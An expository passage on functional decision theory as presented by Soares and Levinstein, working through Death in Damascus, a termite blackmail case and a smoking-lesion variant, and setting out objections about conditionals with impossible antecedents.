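Functional decision theory gives up on taking both boxes. Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein present it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as a successor to earlier proposals by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wei Dai. The theory treats a person as carrying out a decision procedure, a function that takes their situation as input and gives an act as output. The person should ask what would happen if this procedure had a given output, and choose the output with the best expected result:

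F(A) = Σ P(K if the procedure outputs A) u(A, K).

Under causal decision theory, the man compares his options by supposing that only his act changes, so Death's prediction stays the same. Under functional decision theory, he supposes that the output of his decision procedure changes everywhere the procedure runs. If Death made his prediction by working through that procedure, the prediction would change too, even though the man's choice cannot cause anything in the past.

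In the version that Soares and Levinstein discuss, Death never errs, life is worth $1,000 and the journey to Aleppo costs $1. The man dies whether his procedure outputs "go" or "stay", but going also costs him the dollar, so he should stay. They contrast this with a causal deliberator who reaches equilibrium, picks a city with matching probabilities, and so pays to travel to certain death nearly half the time. With a Death who is right nine times in ten and a travel cost of 0.1, F is 0 for going and 0.1 for staying. Under the theory, the man should also buy a coin that Death cannot predict, if the price is low enough.

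So far, these verdicts match those of evidential decision theory. Soares and Levinstein separate the two theories with a case of blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if the homeowner has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will refuse.

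Once the letter has arrived, paying would be conclusive evidence that she has no termites, so under evidential decision theory she should pay. Under functional decision theory she should refuse, because her procedure affects whether the predictor, who has worked out what she would do, sends the letter, but not whether she has termites. A homeowner disposed to pay has termites just as often as one disposed to refuse, and sometimes loses an extra $1,000.

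The theory's advice to Mary depends on details that Joyce leaves out. A lesion cannot change the output of a mathematical function, so if it makes people more likely to shoot, it must do so in some other way. Soares and Levinstein suppose that some people shoot or refrain automatically, whatever the theory recommends, and that the lesion affects which they do. Let y be the probability that a person acts automatically. The recommendation makes a difference only to the others, whose probability of having the lesion is still 0.2. Recommending shooting is therefore worth 2(1 − y), and recommending refraining is worth 0. On this reading Mary should shoot, although graded ratifiability and evidential decision theory both recommend refraining.

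Causal decision theorists can accept some of the reasoning behind the functional theory without accepting its verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can think it wise, before the predictor acts, to become disposed to take one box, and still think it irrational to take one box afterwards. Similarly, they can say it would have been good for the man to be someone who buys coins, but that this gives him no reason to buy one now that Death has filled in the book.

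The main objection concerns the word "if" in the formula for F. A function always gives the same output for the same input. If the man's procedure in fact outputs "stay", it is mathematically impossible for it to output "go", yet using the theory requires working out where Death would be if it did. Ordinary accounts of such conditionals don't help with this. On Robert Stalnaker's account, for example, a conditional with an impossible first part is automatically true, so it would be true both that Death would be in Aleppo and that he would be in Damascus.

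Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that the theory needs an account of these conditionals and that nobody has a complete one. The theory also needs a way to decide when two different procedures are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. Soares and Levinstein think the right answers are clear in the cases they discuss, because two copies of one function must give the same output.

The case is less clear when Death is right only nine times in ten. He might be running an imperfect copy of the man's reasoning, or he might have noticed that men with good camels usually leave. In the second case, the prediction does not depend on the output of the man's procedure, so the functional theory must treat the entry as fixed, just as causal decision theory does. The man would then have to use his credence about the entry, which changes with his inclination, so the instability would return.
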